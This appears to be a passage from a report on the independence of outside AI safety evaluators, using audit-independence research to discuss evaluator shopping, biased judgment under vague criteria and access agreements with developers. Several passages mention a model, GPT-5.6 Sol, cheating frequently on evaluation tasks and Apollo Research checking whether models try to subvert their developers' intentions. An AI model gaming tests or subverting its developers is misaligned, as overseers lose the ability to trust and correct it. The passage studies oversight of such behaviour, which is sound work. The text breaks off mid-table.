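A client's threat to dismiss an evaluator has little force if the dismissal would hurt the client more than a bad report would. Teoh (1992), in *Auditor Independence, Dismissal Threats, and the Market Reaction to Auditor Switches*, connected such threats to how investors interpret a change of auditor. If investors assume that a company that changes auditor is hiding something, the change will damage its share price. If companies often change auditor for harmless reasons, investors will learn less from any one change, and an unhappy client can leave with less damage to its share price.

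Much therefore depends on whether outsiders can see that a developer has changed evaluators. A US listed company must announce that it has changed auditor and disclose certain disagreements with the old one, but a developer that doesn't invite an evaluator back can often say nothing. OpenAI made this harder for itself by publicly naming its four assessors, since people would probably ask why if it dropped one.

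The client also needs to be able to find another auditor who would report more favorably. Magee and Tseng (1990), in *Audit Pricing and Independence*, found that the value of incumbency alone does not generally threaten independence. The threat arises when auditors disagree about how to report something. If all competent auditors would insist on reporting $120,000 of first-year revenue from the support contract, a company that dismisses one for doing so will pay to bring in a successor who insists on the same figure. The incumbent can therefore refuse to change it even with a great deal of income at stake. But two auditors could in good faith accept different values for the investment in gold, so a company that wants the higher value can look for an auditor who already believes in it.

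*Evaluator shopping* is seeking out, or threatening to seek out, an evaluator who will give a more favourable verdict. It can happen without anyone being dishonest. Suppose ten evaluators honestly disagree about how strict to be, and developers keep inviting back the five most lenient. After a few years, the evaluators with the most experience and the best access will be lenient ones, even though none of them changed its views to please anyone. Checking each evaluator's honesty would not reveal the problem. The disagreement among ESG ratings gives some idea of how much choice a developer could have.

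### Why an incentive also needs room for judgment

Johnstone, Sutton and Warfield (2001) turned these ideas into a framework for audit in *Antecedents and Consequences of Independence Risk*. In the framework, independence is at risk when two conditions hold together:

- The auditor has an incentive to favour the client. Some incentives are direct, such as shares in the client, a fee that depends on the result, heavy dependence on the client's fees or the hope of a job there. Others are less direct, such as friendship with the client's staff or having to review one's own earlier work.
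- The matter calls for judgment. The accounting may be difficult, or the auditor may have to decide whether an error is large enough to matter or how much testing to do.

Safeguards such as oversight by regulators and a firm's own policies can reduce the risk. An auditor who badly wants to please her client can do little to help it on the support contract unless she signs a figure she knows is wrong. On the gold, she only has to find one comparison slightly more persuasive than the other, and she may not notice why she does. Experiments with auditors have tested the extent of this less conscious bias.

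The framework is useful because it applies to each decision separately, whereas people often argue about whether an evaluator as a whole is independent. METR had the same incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI throughout its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It had a standard method for scoring the model's cheating, but no comparable rule for deciding whether Sol's visible misbehaviour was alarming or reassuring, and it chose the more reassuring interpretation. That interpretation may be right, but a reader with limited time to check METR's work for bias should focus on how METR reached it.

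The two conditions don't cover everything that can go wrong, since an evaluator without any conflict of interest can also be mistaken.

### A constructed example

A small calculation shows how incentive and judgment combine. All of its numbers are invented. An evaluator has found something that deserves an adverse finding, meaning a published judgment that the developer's claim is false, unsupported or short of the criteria. It can publish the finding or write a lenient report. Four quantities matter:

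- V is the incumbency value of the developer to the evaluator.
- q is the chance that an adverse finding loses the developer as a client.
- L is what the evaluator loses if somebody exposes a lenient report, for example in lawsuits, funding or reputation.
- d is the chance that somebody does expose it.

Candour costs the evaluator qV on average, and leniency costs it dL. Leniency therefore pays when

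qV > dL

In this example, V is 8 and L is 20, in any unit of value. The table shows the cases with and without a clear standard, plus two in between.

| Case | q | d | Cost of candour (qV) | Cost of leniency (dL) | Which is cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear standard | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 10 | Candour |
| Only q changes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 10 | Candour |
| Only d changes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2 | Candour |
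| No standard | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 2 | Leniency |

The evaluator values the client as much in the last case as in the first, and exposure would hurt it just as badly. Neither change in the odds is enough by itself to make leniency the better choice for the evaluator, but the two together are. With other numbers, one change could be enough. If L were 5, the fall in d alone would reduce the expected loss from leniency to 0.5, below the expected loss of 0.8 from candour.

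Without a standard, candour would again be in the evaluator's interest if the loss from exposure rose above 40, the chance of exposure rose above 0.2, or the incumbency value fell below 4. The incumbency value could fall that far if the evaluator found other clients that were nearly as good.

A missing standard would plausibly raise q for the reason Magee and Tseng give. When evaluators can reasonably disagree, a developer that dislikes a verdict has a decent chance of getting a better one elsewhere. It can also justify leaving by saying that it disagreed with the evaluator's methods, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that is true. The developer may even sincerely feel that a test the evaluator invented was unfair, whereas a manager who has broken a written rule usually knows it.

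Without a standard, the chance of exposure, d, would plausibly fall, because a critic who wants to show that a report was lenient has no benchmark to compare it with. If a standard requires 20 days of testing, anybody can see that an evaluator who did four fell short, but if there is no required number, the evaluator can say that four days were enough for its purposes. Even a critic who repeats the work and reaches a harsher verdict has only shown that two evaluators disagree.

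Some forces work in the other direction. If only two or three organisations can do the work, a developer may have nobody else to turn to, which keeps q down. An auditor can also defend herself in court by showing that she followed the standard, so an evaluator with no standard to cite may fear being judged in hindsight and become more careful, a possibility that economists have explored in models of vague auditing standards. The formula also leaves out conscience, which presumably settles the matter for many evaluators, and it assumes that the evaluator knows what an honest report would be. In practice, doubt about that often makes leniency easy. The direction in which q and d move is easier to defend than the size of the movement, which the numbers in the table make look more precise than it is.

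### When the interests coincide

The audited party sometimes wants a strict evaluator. Simunic and Stein describe a company that is happy with its local accounting firm but changes to a well-known national one when it first sells shares to the public. They argue that the change may be rational, although people often attribute it to pressure from the banks that sell the shares or to prejudice against small firms. Investors who don't trust a company's accounts will pay less for its shares, so a company that wants a good price needs an auditor whom investors believe, and one known for leniency would not help.

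For such a company, q is low even for an auditor who reports bad news, because if the company dismissed her it would lose the credibility it was paying for. A developer could be in the same position if it wanted to sell to hospitals that insisted on a believable safety report.

This only works if buyers can tell a strong report from a weak one and pay less for the weak one. Simunic and Stein reviewed the early evidence on whether they do. One study followed 51 listed companies that moved between the eight largest audit firms and smaller ones. Share prices tended to rise after a move to a large firm and fall after a move away from one, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. One study of fees found no premium for the largest firms across 397 US audits, while another found a clear premium among 136 Australian companies. Simunic and Stein called the results "suggestive but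 inconclusive", partly because the price of an audit is hard to separate from the amount of work in it.

Buyers of AI systems have a harder job than those investors, who could at least assume that every audit had to meet the same minimum standards. A hospital comparing two safety reports that use different tests and thresholds may be unable to tell which is stricter, and so treat them alike. The developer that paid for the stricter report then gets nothing extra for it.

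The people harmed may also not be customers. If a model helps somebody make a pathogen, most of the victims will never have bought the model, so they can't protect themselves by paying less for it. Market discipline can align a developer's interests with those of its customers without accounting for anyone else's.

Liability can partly offset this. *Engagement risk* is the evaluator's exposure to loss from taking on a client, such as through lawsuits or a damaged reputation. A very large client pays an auditor large fees, but it is also the most dangerous to favour because its investors can lose enormous sums and sue. In the constructed example, V and L would both rise, and the auditor might well become stricter.

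Liability works in this way only if somebody has a realistic claim against the evaluator. According to *Weak Incentives for Audit Quality*, companies want good audits when owners and managers have conflicting interests, and auditors provide them because they fear lawsuits and damage to their reputation. The paper studies broker-dealers, firms that trade securities, where these incentives are weak. An AI evaluator could easily be in a similar position. If it charges nothing, limits its liability by contract and warns readers not to rely on its report, anyone who relies on it anyway will find it difficult to sue.

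### When the bias runs towards severity

Evaluators may be too kind to the developers they depend on, but some would gain more from an alarming report. A nonprofit may depend on donors who give because they fear catastrophe from AI, and a reassuring report gives them less reason to keep giving. Alarming findings also get more publicity than reassuring ones. Companies that sell safety testing gain business when customers think the dangers are serious enough to test for.

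Using the same invented numbers, suppose the evaluator finds nothing very alarming but could bring in donations worth 7 by writing an alarming report anyway. Without a standard, it would risk 4 in lost business, plus 2 for the chance that somebody shows the alarm to be unfounded, and would come out ahead by 1. With a clear standard, the risk of exposure alone would cost it 10. A missing standard therefore leaves more room for both biases, and which is stronger depends on who supports the evaluator.

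Fear of blame can also make an evaluator too severe, even when no donor or journalist is involved. If it clears a model that later helps somebody do serious harm, people will reread its report and ask how it missed the danger, but if it wrongly delays a useful model for six months, most of the people who would have benefited will never know. Finding problems is therefore safer for the evaluator, even when it isn't best for the public. False alarms also lead readers to ignore later warnings.

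An evaluator can be biased toward harshness and toward leniency at once. Suppose it depends on money from donors who worry about AI and on access from a developer. It would please both by reporting that the technology is frightening and that this developer is unusually responsible. Such a report could be too harsh on the technology and too kind to the developer, yet it might strike readers as balanced. A reader should therefore ask, for each claim, who would be pleased by it and what they could do for the evaluator.

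A finding deserves more weight when it goes against the evaluator's incentives. METR partly depends on OpenAI's goodwill, so its report that Sol cheated frequently is more convincing than praise would have been. Similarly, a report of no problems from an organisation that raises money by warning about AI deserves more weight than another warning.

### Whether reputation is enough

Some economists think that auditors' concern for their own reputation deals with most of these problems. An evaluator can't sell reports that nobody believes, so it should protect its reputation even without rules requiring it to. *Auditing the Auditors* (Gunther and Moore, 2002), by two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, describes market forces' "successful track record in disciplining ineffective auditors" and warns against restrictive measures that raise the cost of audits unnecessarily. The concern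 about cost is reasonable, since rules also take up time that evaluators could spend looking for problems.

But an error damages an evaluator's reputation only if people find out about it and can tell who made it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* describes a case where both happened. Phar-Mor, the largest discount drugstore chain in the United States, filed for bankruptcy protection in 1992 after the discovery of a fraud. It had overstated its earnings by $985 million over three years, partly by inflating its inventory. Its auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, had failed to detect the fraud, and a federal jury found them liable to a group of investors.

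The error came to light because the company couldn't pay its bills with profits it hadn't made. Investors could compare the audited figures with what the company actually had. Blame was then fairly easy to assign, since Coopers & Lybrand had audited those accounts and checking inventory is an ordinary part of an audit. Even so, the overstatement went on for three years before it was discovered.

An AI evaluator's error may stay hidden for years. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model has a 0.1% chance per year of contributing to a disaster, and the true chance is 5%. The chance of five years passing without such a disaster is then 0.95^5, or about 77%, so the lenient report would probably still look fine, and the evaluator could show its next client a clean record. If a disaster did happen, the 0.1% figure would at least embarrass the evaluator, whereas an evaluator that had only written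 "low risk" could say that low-risk events sometimes happen.

An evaluator that is too severe is just as hard to detect. If it warns of a danger that never appears, no one can tell from the record whether the warning was wrong or whether it led the developer to fix the problem.

When something does go wrong, the evaluator's interests are only one possible explanation. The developer may have changed the model after the evaluation, or a user may have removed its safeguards. The evaluator may have had too little time, as SecureBio did with Astra. It may also have applied the developer's own framework and correctly found that the model met it. Some of these explanations will be valid, but outsiders will have trouble telling which.

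An evaluator has one reputation with the public, for being right, and another with developers, for being reasonable to work with. If developers decide which evaluators get access, their opinion may matter more to the evaluator than the public's. Several mild reports in a row could improve its reputation with developers immediately while damaging its public reputation only slowly.

Reputation is a better check on evaluators for some AI claims than for others. If an evaluator reports that a model can't complete a certain kind of cyberattack, and another team gets the same version to do it the following week with the same tools, readers will know the evaluator was wrong. Judgments about rare disasters or a model's hidden intentions seldom get such a test. An evaluator that wants readers to trust its reputation can make its work easier to check by recording which version it tested and how, putting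 numbers on its risk estimates, and keeping its tests so that others can rerun them. People are then more likely to catch its mistakes, so an evaluator that expects to make many has less reason to do this.

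## How judgment shifts when criteria are vague

An evaluator who has to interpret a vague criterion may come to believe the convenient interpretation and report it in good faith. Comparing the incentives for candour and leniency misses this, because it assumes that the evaluator knows what an honest report would be and decides whether to write it. Accounting researchers have tested the effect by giving people the same facts and changing who gains from the answer. On the whole, they found that people's interests shift their judgment modestly, and that the shift can be larger when the criteria are vague.

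### One phrase, two meanings

*Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards* (Hackenbrack and Nelson, 1996) tested whether experienced auditors would read the phrase "reasonably estimated" in opposite ways. Under the US rules of the time, a company that would probably lose a lawsuit had to record the loss immediately if it could reasonably estimate the amount. A company that wanted to report a higher profit would therefore want its auditor to decide that the loss could not be reasonably estimated. But a company that sold goods with a right of return could record the sales immediately only if it could reasonably estimate the returns, so it would want its auditor to decide that such an estimate was possible.

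The experiment used this kind of reversal. Some auditors had a rule under which a "yes" justified *aggressive* reporting, which leans towards the result management wants, while others had a rule under which it justified *conservative* reporting, which leans the other way. Hackenbrack and Nelson also varied the engagement risk, such as the danger of a lawsuit. The table shows which way the auditors leaned when they decided whether the company could reasonably estimate the amount.

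| Engagement risk | When "yes" justifies aggressive reporting | When "no" justifies aggressive reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Yes | No |
| High | No | Yes |

The auditors read the phrase in whichever way supported the result that suited them. At moderate risk they chose the reading that kept the client happy, and at high risk they chose the one that protected themselves. A general tendency to be strict or relaxed about estimates would not explain this, because it would have led them towards the same answer under both rules. Fear of a lawsuit reversed their reading, but nothing in the results suggests that it made the reading more accurate.

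In *The persuasiveness of audit evidence*, Salterio and Koonce (1997) asked audit managers and partners to decide on a client's proposed accounting in light of precedents. According to a review of this research by Nelson (2002), *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards*, the auditors tended to insist on the treatment in the precedents when all of them agreed, but to allow the client's more aggressive choice when they conflicted. Auditors would therefore probably let a company carry its gold at $15 million if it could cite the rule on investment property.

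Vagueness doesn't always help the client. In *The Impact of Rule Precision, Information Ambiguity, and Conflicting Incentives*, Brink, Gooden and Kohli Mishra (2014) gave people a financial incentive to report aggressively and varied the precision of the rule and the ambiguity of the information. At moderate ambiguity, the effect of one depended on the other. The researchers had expected this because imprecise rules and ambiguous information both leave room for biased reasoning. But people reported less aggressively at high ambiguity than at moderate, which the researchers attribute to *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of taking risks when the odds are unclear. Nelson describes a similar result from his work with Kinney, in which auditors reported more conservatively when the relevant probabilities were ambiguous than when they were precise.

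An AI evaluator with almost no usable evidence may be cautious about giving reassurance. The danger is probably greater when the results are suggestive and the threshold is loose enough for the evaluator to rationalize either verdict.

Pressure from a client can also backfire. In research described in Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma*, auditors proposed smaller corrections to the accounts when they felt more affinity for the client, and when the client pressed them openly. But they proposed larger corrections when the pressure felt so intense that it threatened their self-image as independent professionals. A developer that stays friendly may therefore have more influence than one that makes threats.

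### Whether anyone backs a strict auditor

An auditor who resists a client needs others to take her side, and they are less likely to do so when the criteria are vague. In a 1985 experiment, Knapp asked senior loan officers, who use audited accounts to decide on loans, how likely a client was to get its way in a dispute with its auditor. The disputes varied in four respects: how precisely the technical standards dealt with the issue, the client's financial condition, whether the audit firm also sold the client consulting services, and how competitive the audit market was. The loan officers thought the client was more likely to win when the standards were imprecise on the issue, and when the client was financially healthy.

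The result about financial health may not hold everywhere, since *Bankers' Perceptions of Factors Affecting Auditor Independence* (1989) reports no such effect among bankers in New Zealand. Knapp measured lenders' beliefs about auditors, which are evidence about independence in appearance and only indirect evidence about what auditors do.

Loan officers in Knapp's dissertation, *An integrative empirical analysis of auditor independence*, favored three remedies: disclosing significant disagreements, disclosing any corrections the auditor had proposed and the client had refused, and rotating audit staff. Partners at national accounting firms were more sceptical and supported only mandatory audit committees, the board committees that oversee a company's audit.

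These committees may be least helpful when the auditor most needs them. Nelson describes a later experiment by Knapp in which committee members were less likely to back the auditor in a dispute over whether an item was large enough to matter than in a dispute over a mandatory disclosure. *Audit Committee Support for Auditors* likewise reports more support when the disputed item could be measured precisely. Support also rose when the auditor explained the consequences of an error, such as a break in the company's earnings trend, as well as its size. An AI evaluator with no rule to cite could likewise describe what might happen if the developer ignored its finding.

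If the dispute ends in court, a jury may have to judge the auditor. In *Can Reporting Norms Create a Safe Harbor?*, Kadous and Mercer (2012) gave 749 mock jurors cases that paired the same client reporting with either a precise or an imprecise accounting standard. Jurors returned fewer verdicts against the auditor under the imprecise standard than under the precise one when the reporting was aggressive enough to violate the precise standard, especially if other companies in the industry reported the same way. They returned more when the reporting was mild enough to comply with the precise standard, but only if the client was more aggressive than its industry.

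*Are Juries More Likely to Second-Guess Auditors under Imprecise Accounting Standards?* reports a related experiment. Under the imprecise standard, jurors second-guessed auditors less when the auditors had allowed aggressive reporting and more when the client's reporting was conservative. US auditors had worried that vaguer standards would expose them to more lawsuits, but this experiment supports that worry only for auditors with conservative clients.

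Brown, Majors and Peecher (2020), in *Evidence on how different interventions affect juror assessment*, note that under realistic conditions jurors judge audit firms too harshly when a fraud emerges after a clean report. Most lawsuits against auditors settle before a jury hears them. Still, industry practice seemed to protect auditors from negligence verdicts in Kadous and Mercer's experiment, even though accounting rules put it in the last group of sources that a company may consult. If short tests with little access become normal in AI, an evaluator could defend a weak test by pointing out that other evaluators' tests are just as weak.

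### The argument that impartiality is impossible

In 1997, Max Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein argued in MIT Sloan Management Review that auditors cannot be impartial while the companies they audit hire, pay and fire them. They thought that auditors rarely collude with clients and that bad audits usually result from *self-serving bias*, the unconscious tendency to confuse what benefits us with what is fair or true. The bias affects an auditor while she is forming her opinion, so by the time she writes her report she sincerely believes it. If so, neither appeals to her integrity nor the distant threat of a lawsuit will help much.

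Their main evidence is a mock lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Participants read the same police reports, medical reports and depositions, then negotiated a settlement as either the plaintiff or the defendant. If they failed to agree, they paid a substantial penalty and a judge's earlier decision set the amount. Before negotiating, each participant privately predicted that decision. Plaintiffs predicted much larger awards than defendants did, and the size of the gap strongly predicted whether a pair settled.

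The researchers then tried to remove the bias by paying participants for accurate predictions and having them write an essay arguing for the other side, but neither measure had a detectable effect. When told about the bias, participants expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. The bias fell substantially when the researchers assigned roles only after participants had read the documents, and almost all of those pairs settled quickly.

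Auditors are supposed to be impartial. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether their judgments depend on who employs them. The study used 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases for which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they worked for an outside investor considering buying into the company. The company's auditors approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the investor's auditors. If the employer had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

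Moore and colleagues then ran an experiment with 112 members of the public in groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a company, and an agent for each. The agents also gave a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure. The size of the bias did not depend significantly on whether agents earned a fixed fee, earned a share of the result or hoped for future business.

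These results support the claim that people can be biased without knowing how much. They don't show that impartiality is impossible, since the auditors who worked for the company still rejected its accounting 71% of the time. When those auditors had to say what the right accounting would be, their answers were not significantly more favorable than those of the investor's auditors. All five cases were vague, so the experiment can't show that vagueness made the bias worse. Evidence that it does comes from experiments such as Salterio and Koonce's, which compared clear guidance with mixed guidance.

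### Training, review, liability and the real world

Auditors' professional training may not enable them to resist this. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, neither age nor years of auditing experience affected the results. Nelson also describes a study by Marchant and colleagues in which more experienced tax preparers were more likely to rely on a poorly matched precedent when it supported their client. Tax preparers may act as advocates, so the comparison is unfair to auditors, but the study shows that expertise can make someone better at finding excuses. Professional identity may be more useful than technical training. In an experiment by King, also cited by Nelson, identifying with a group of fellow auditors appeared to discourage aggressive reporting.

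Auditors also work in teams, where senior members review junior members' work. This helps only if the reviewer's opinion doesn't shape the work under review. Wilks found that audit managers were more likely to reach a partner's preliminary conclusion about whether a company would survive, particularly if they heard it before looking at the evidence. Kennedy and colleagues found that auditors considered a decision easier to justify once they had consulted another partner, regardless of how closely they followed the advice. In other experiments in Nelson's review, however, auditors who had to justify the accuracy of their decisions documented more of the relevant information and gave less undue weight to whatever they had seen last.

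Liability clearly affects auditors' judgment, since Hackenbrack and Nelson's auditors shifted from aggressive to conservative when engagement risk was greater. That counts against the claim that remote penalties can't affect unconscious bias. But fear of liability doesn't necessarily make auditors more accurate, and the jury experiments suggest that liability is weaker under vague standards for the auditors who most need discipline.

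The two camps argued over this after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) used the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their noticing. Nelson (2006), in *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing*, replied that they gave too little credit to recent reforms, which changed the incentives of clients as well as auditors, and called for more research before further reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, answered that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Nelson's point about clients is a good one, because the experiments usually take the client's behaviour as given, and a client that faces penalties of its own may never propose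 the aggressive accounting.

The most serious objection is that laboratory tasks are very different from real audits. An auditor who reads a one-page case has no colleagues to consult and no records to check. Laboratory tasks could also understate the problem, because being told on paper who hired you is a much weaker influence than working with a client for years. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley came closer to real audits by asking 253 audit managers and partners about 515 attempts by clients to manipulate earnings. When the client hadn't designed a transaction to fit the standard, auditors required a correction in 62% of attempts under precise standards and 39% under imprecise ones. Precise standards helped much less when the client had designed the transaction to satisfy them, and auditors required a correction in only 7 of 46 such attempts.

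These are auditors' accounts of their own conduct, but they are consistent with the experiments. *Auditor Independence in Fact*, a review of laboratory work and studies of company records, however, describes the wider findings as mixed. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided much of the artificiality of laboratory work by changing who chose and paid real environmental auditors.

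### What carries over to AI evaluators

None of these participants judged an AI system, so the effect sizes don't transfer to AI evaluation. The same mechanism probably applies, though, because it requires only a person with an interest in the answer and a question with more than one defensible answer. AI evaluation involves both, and AI evaluators have fewer settled precedents to constrain them than auditors do.

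The experiments with agents also suggest that an evaluator can be biased even if it charges no fee. Agents on a fixed fee favoured their side although they gained nothing by it. But the experimenters had told them to represent that side, whereas nobody tells METR to represent OpenAI. Evaluators may also identify with someone other than the developer. A person who joined an evaluation nonprofit because they worried about AI could unconsciously lean towards reading vague results as signs of danger.

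The evidence is weaker on whether an evaluator embedded in a developer would be more biased than one who works at a distance. Moore and colleagues varied how well agents knew the people they represented and found no significant effect on the agents' private valuations. But the closest relationship they tested was a few minutes of conversation, which is much less contact than months in the same office.

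A simple experiment could directly test whether the accounting results apply to AI evaluators. Researchers would give evaluators the same records of a model's behaviour, telling half that the developer had hired them and the other half that an insurer had. In each half, some would get a definition of "meaningful help with making a pathogen" and the rest would choose their own. The accounting results would apply if the developer's evaluators cleared the model more often and the gap was wider without the definition.

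Researchers would have difficulty finding enough people in a field with a few dozen organisations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between 29% and 21%, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 460 independent judgments from each half. Detecting the effect of the definition would take many more.

### Noticing a shifted judgment

The same arithmetic applies to anyone who tries to detect bias by counting an evaluator's verdicts. An evaluator that publishes a few reports a year could have a bias as large as the auditors' for decades before its record showed it. Readers therefore have to look at the reasoning, and the experiments suggest several things to look for:

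- A phrase changes meaning between reports, and each meaning suits the developer concerned. "Severe harm" might cover financial losses in one report and only deaths in another.
- The report combines a strict criterion with generous treatment of the evidence. Nelson describes tax preparers who faced a stricter standard and made decisions just as aggressive as before, by interpreting the evidence more liberally.
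- The evaluator repeats tests with inconvenient results but accepts convenient results the first time. Experiments in Nelson's review found that auditors who knew the preferences of the person they answered to searched for information in a biased way.
- A precedent resembles the case only superficially, or the report leaves out a better match that points the other way.
- A harsh finding comes before a lenient one.

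*The Unintended Consequences of Material Weakness Reporting* (Bauer, Bucaro and Estep, 2020) found in an experiment that auditors accepted more aggressive accounting after reporting a serious weakness in the client's internal controls than after reporting none. The paper attributes this to *licensing*, in which doing something creditable makes people feel entitled to be less strict afterwards. A finding that goes against an evaluator's interests is still good evidence on its own subject, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the report. METR, for example, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often, and then took a reassuring view of the misbehaviour that OpenAI had disclosed. A fair evaluator could have written the same report, so METR's argument about the disclosed misbehaviour needs checking separately.

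All these signs can have innocent explanations. Auditors with no stake in the answer also disagree about what "probable" means. Clor-Proell and Nelson (2007), in *Accounting standards, implementation guidance, and example-based reasoning*, argue that practitioners tend to decide that their case qualifies for the same treatment as the example in the standard. An evaluator could therefore be lenient because the only published example was lenient.

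Preventing bias is more promising than detecting it. An evaluator can have a second reviewer read the evidence and write down a verdict before learning what the developer or the first reviewer thinks. The mock lawsuit supports this, because people judged more fairly if they read the documents before they had a side, and so does Wilks's result about the partner's opinion. But asking an evaluator who already knows its client to form its own view first may achieve little. Moore and colleagues had some auditors work out the right accounting before they assessed the company's version, and it made no significant difference.

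An evaluator can often hide from a reviewer which answer to a technical question would help the developer, even though the reviewer knows that every developer wants its model to be found safe. METR could ask a reviewer how to score a model that finds hidden answers to a test, without revealing that one rule gives a time horizon of 11 hours and another gives 270 hours. It could also remove the developer's name from the records, although a specialist might still recognise the model.

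The first evaluator should also keep the reviewer's written verdict and explain in the report any decision to depart from it. Kennedy and colleagues found that people can consult a colleague, ignore the advice and still feel more confident, in which case the review may do more harm than good. Reviewing everything twice would be expensive for a small organisation, but most reports depend on a handful of close judgments, which a reviewer could check in a few days.

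## Agreeing access, confidentiality and the right to publish

In frontier AI, the developer decides what evidence an evaluator sees, and a second reviewer can only correct the evaluator's judgment about that evidence. The developer also decides how long the evaluator has to examine it, what the evaluator may publish and whether to invite the evaluator back. Because no standard sets these terms, the evaluator has to negotiate them in an agreement with the company it will examine before the work starts.

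### Why access can bind an evaluator as fees do

An evaluator that takes no fee can still have a lot to lose from an unfavourable report. In CNBC (2026), the Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked what happens to an auditor after such a report: "Is my business going to dry up?" A nonprofit's work depends largely on access, because without it the nonprofit cannot run pre-release tests or review internal records. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

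An evaluator's dependence on the developer for access is in one way harder to remove than its dependence on the developer for fees. A donor or a government can pay the fees instead, but only the developer can provide access to its unreleased models, and it can refuse unless a law compels it. Access affects the evidence as well as the evaluator's motives, so even an honest evaluator who sees only half the records can be wrong without knowing it.

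The voluntary AEF-1 conditions do little about this. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who follows the conditions but worries that the developer won't invite him back unless his report is glowing. AEF-1 sets conditions for one evaluation at a time, so it can't guarantee that an evaluator will be invited to do the next one.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a framework published in November, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) separate control over an evaluation's design from control over the resources it needs, such as computing power, funding and access to models. They credit an evaluator with full control of a resource only if the provider can't withdraw it at will, so a philanthropic grant counts fully but free credits from a provider count only in part. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators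 who controlled the design but not the resources never had more than partial independence. This follows partly from their definitions, since they ask whether an evaluator can test a model adversarially without risking its access, and an evaluator whose provider can cut it off at will is almost certain not to meet that criterion. The projects were also very different from evaluations at frontier laboratories. But the distinction is useful, because METR can design all its tests of a developer's model and still need the developer's permission to run more.

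According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, in the newsletter thezvi, one of OpenAI's November 2026 agreements gives Transluce six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and the two organisations intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. OpenAI may have planned it this way only because it makes sense to start small, but Transluce will write its first report while hoping for the second job.

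### The positions in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in *embedded evaluators*, who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise, including "employee-like access".

The evaluators published their own terms on 18 September in the AI Evaluator Forum's public letter, which more than 200 people had signed by October. Besides limiting ownership and commercial ties, the terms cover access, publication and retaliation. They also ask each developer to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let them say where they disagree with each other and with the developer's staff. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce or SecureBio and would benefit from these terms. Others,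 such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, have a less obvious personal stake.

Bak-Coleman (2026) objected in an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, that the organisations behind the letter are closely connected. For example, one METR board member was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. Such ties are common in a small field and don't show that anyone has acted improperly. But a developer that embeds both organisations may get fewer separate viewpoints than it appears to.

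### Scope

The developer and the evaluator first have to agree on the question the evaluation will answer. A developer has practical reasons to keep it narrow, since its staff have to prepare the material, supervise the visitors and answer their questions, often just before a release. A narrow question is also more likely to get an answer in six weeks. The evaluator worries that the worst problem lies outside the question. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for outside assessments, and a company that chooses the question alone will probably leave its blind spots out.

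METR's agreement with OpenAI is a compromise on scope. In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but the first assessment is limited to misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Within that limit, METR sets its own priorities and chooses which searches and experiments to run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive", so readers can at least see that METR asked for more.

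Apollo Research is to assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models would subvert their developers' intentions:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to do so.
- Strong evaluations and adversarial testing do not bring such behaviour out.
- The models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

These claims are far better criteria than "operating as intended" because they are specific enough to be wrong. The third is especially demanding, since a single episode in a log that Apollo never sees could make it false.

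As thezvi points out, none of the four organisations is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI could therefore break them and still receive favourable reports from all four.

An assessment may also have a different purpose from the one readers assume. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), when outside assessors supply expertise that the developer lacks, they mainly design tests or add capacity for the company rather than judge safety claims. Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks mostly like this, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. It could make the models safer but give outsiders little evidence about whether to trust them.

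### Depth of access

If a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, an evaluator that can only send prompts and read the answers can't easily tell whether the model could have given a correct explanation. The developer can supply a version that doesn't refuse, but the evaluator has to trust that this version works as described. An evaluator that can retrain the model can remove the refusals itself and check whether the model's explanations are correct.

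The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels and match each to one of the Code's own phrases for what can count as appropriate:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit | Phrase in the Code |
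|---|---|---|---|---|
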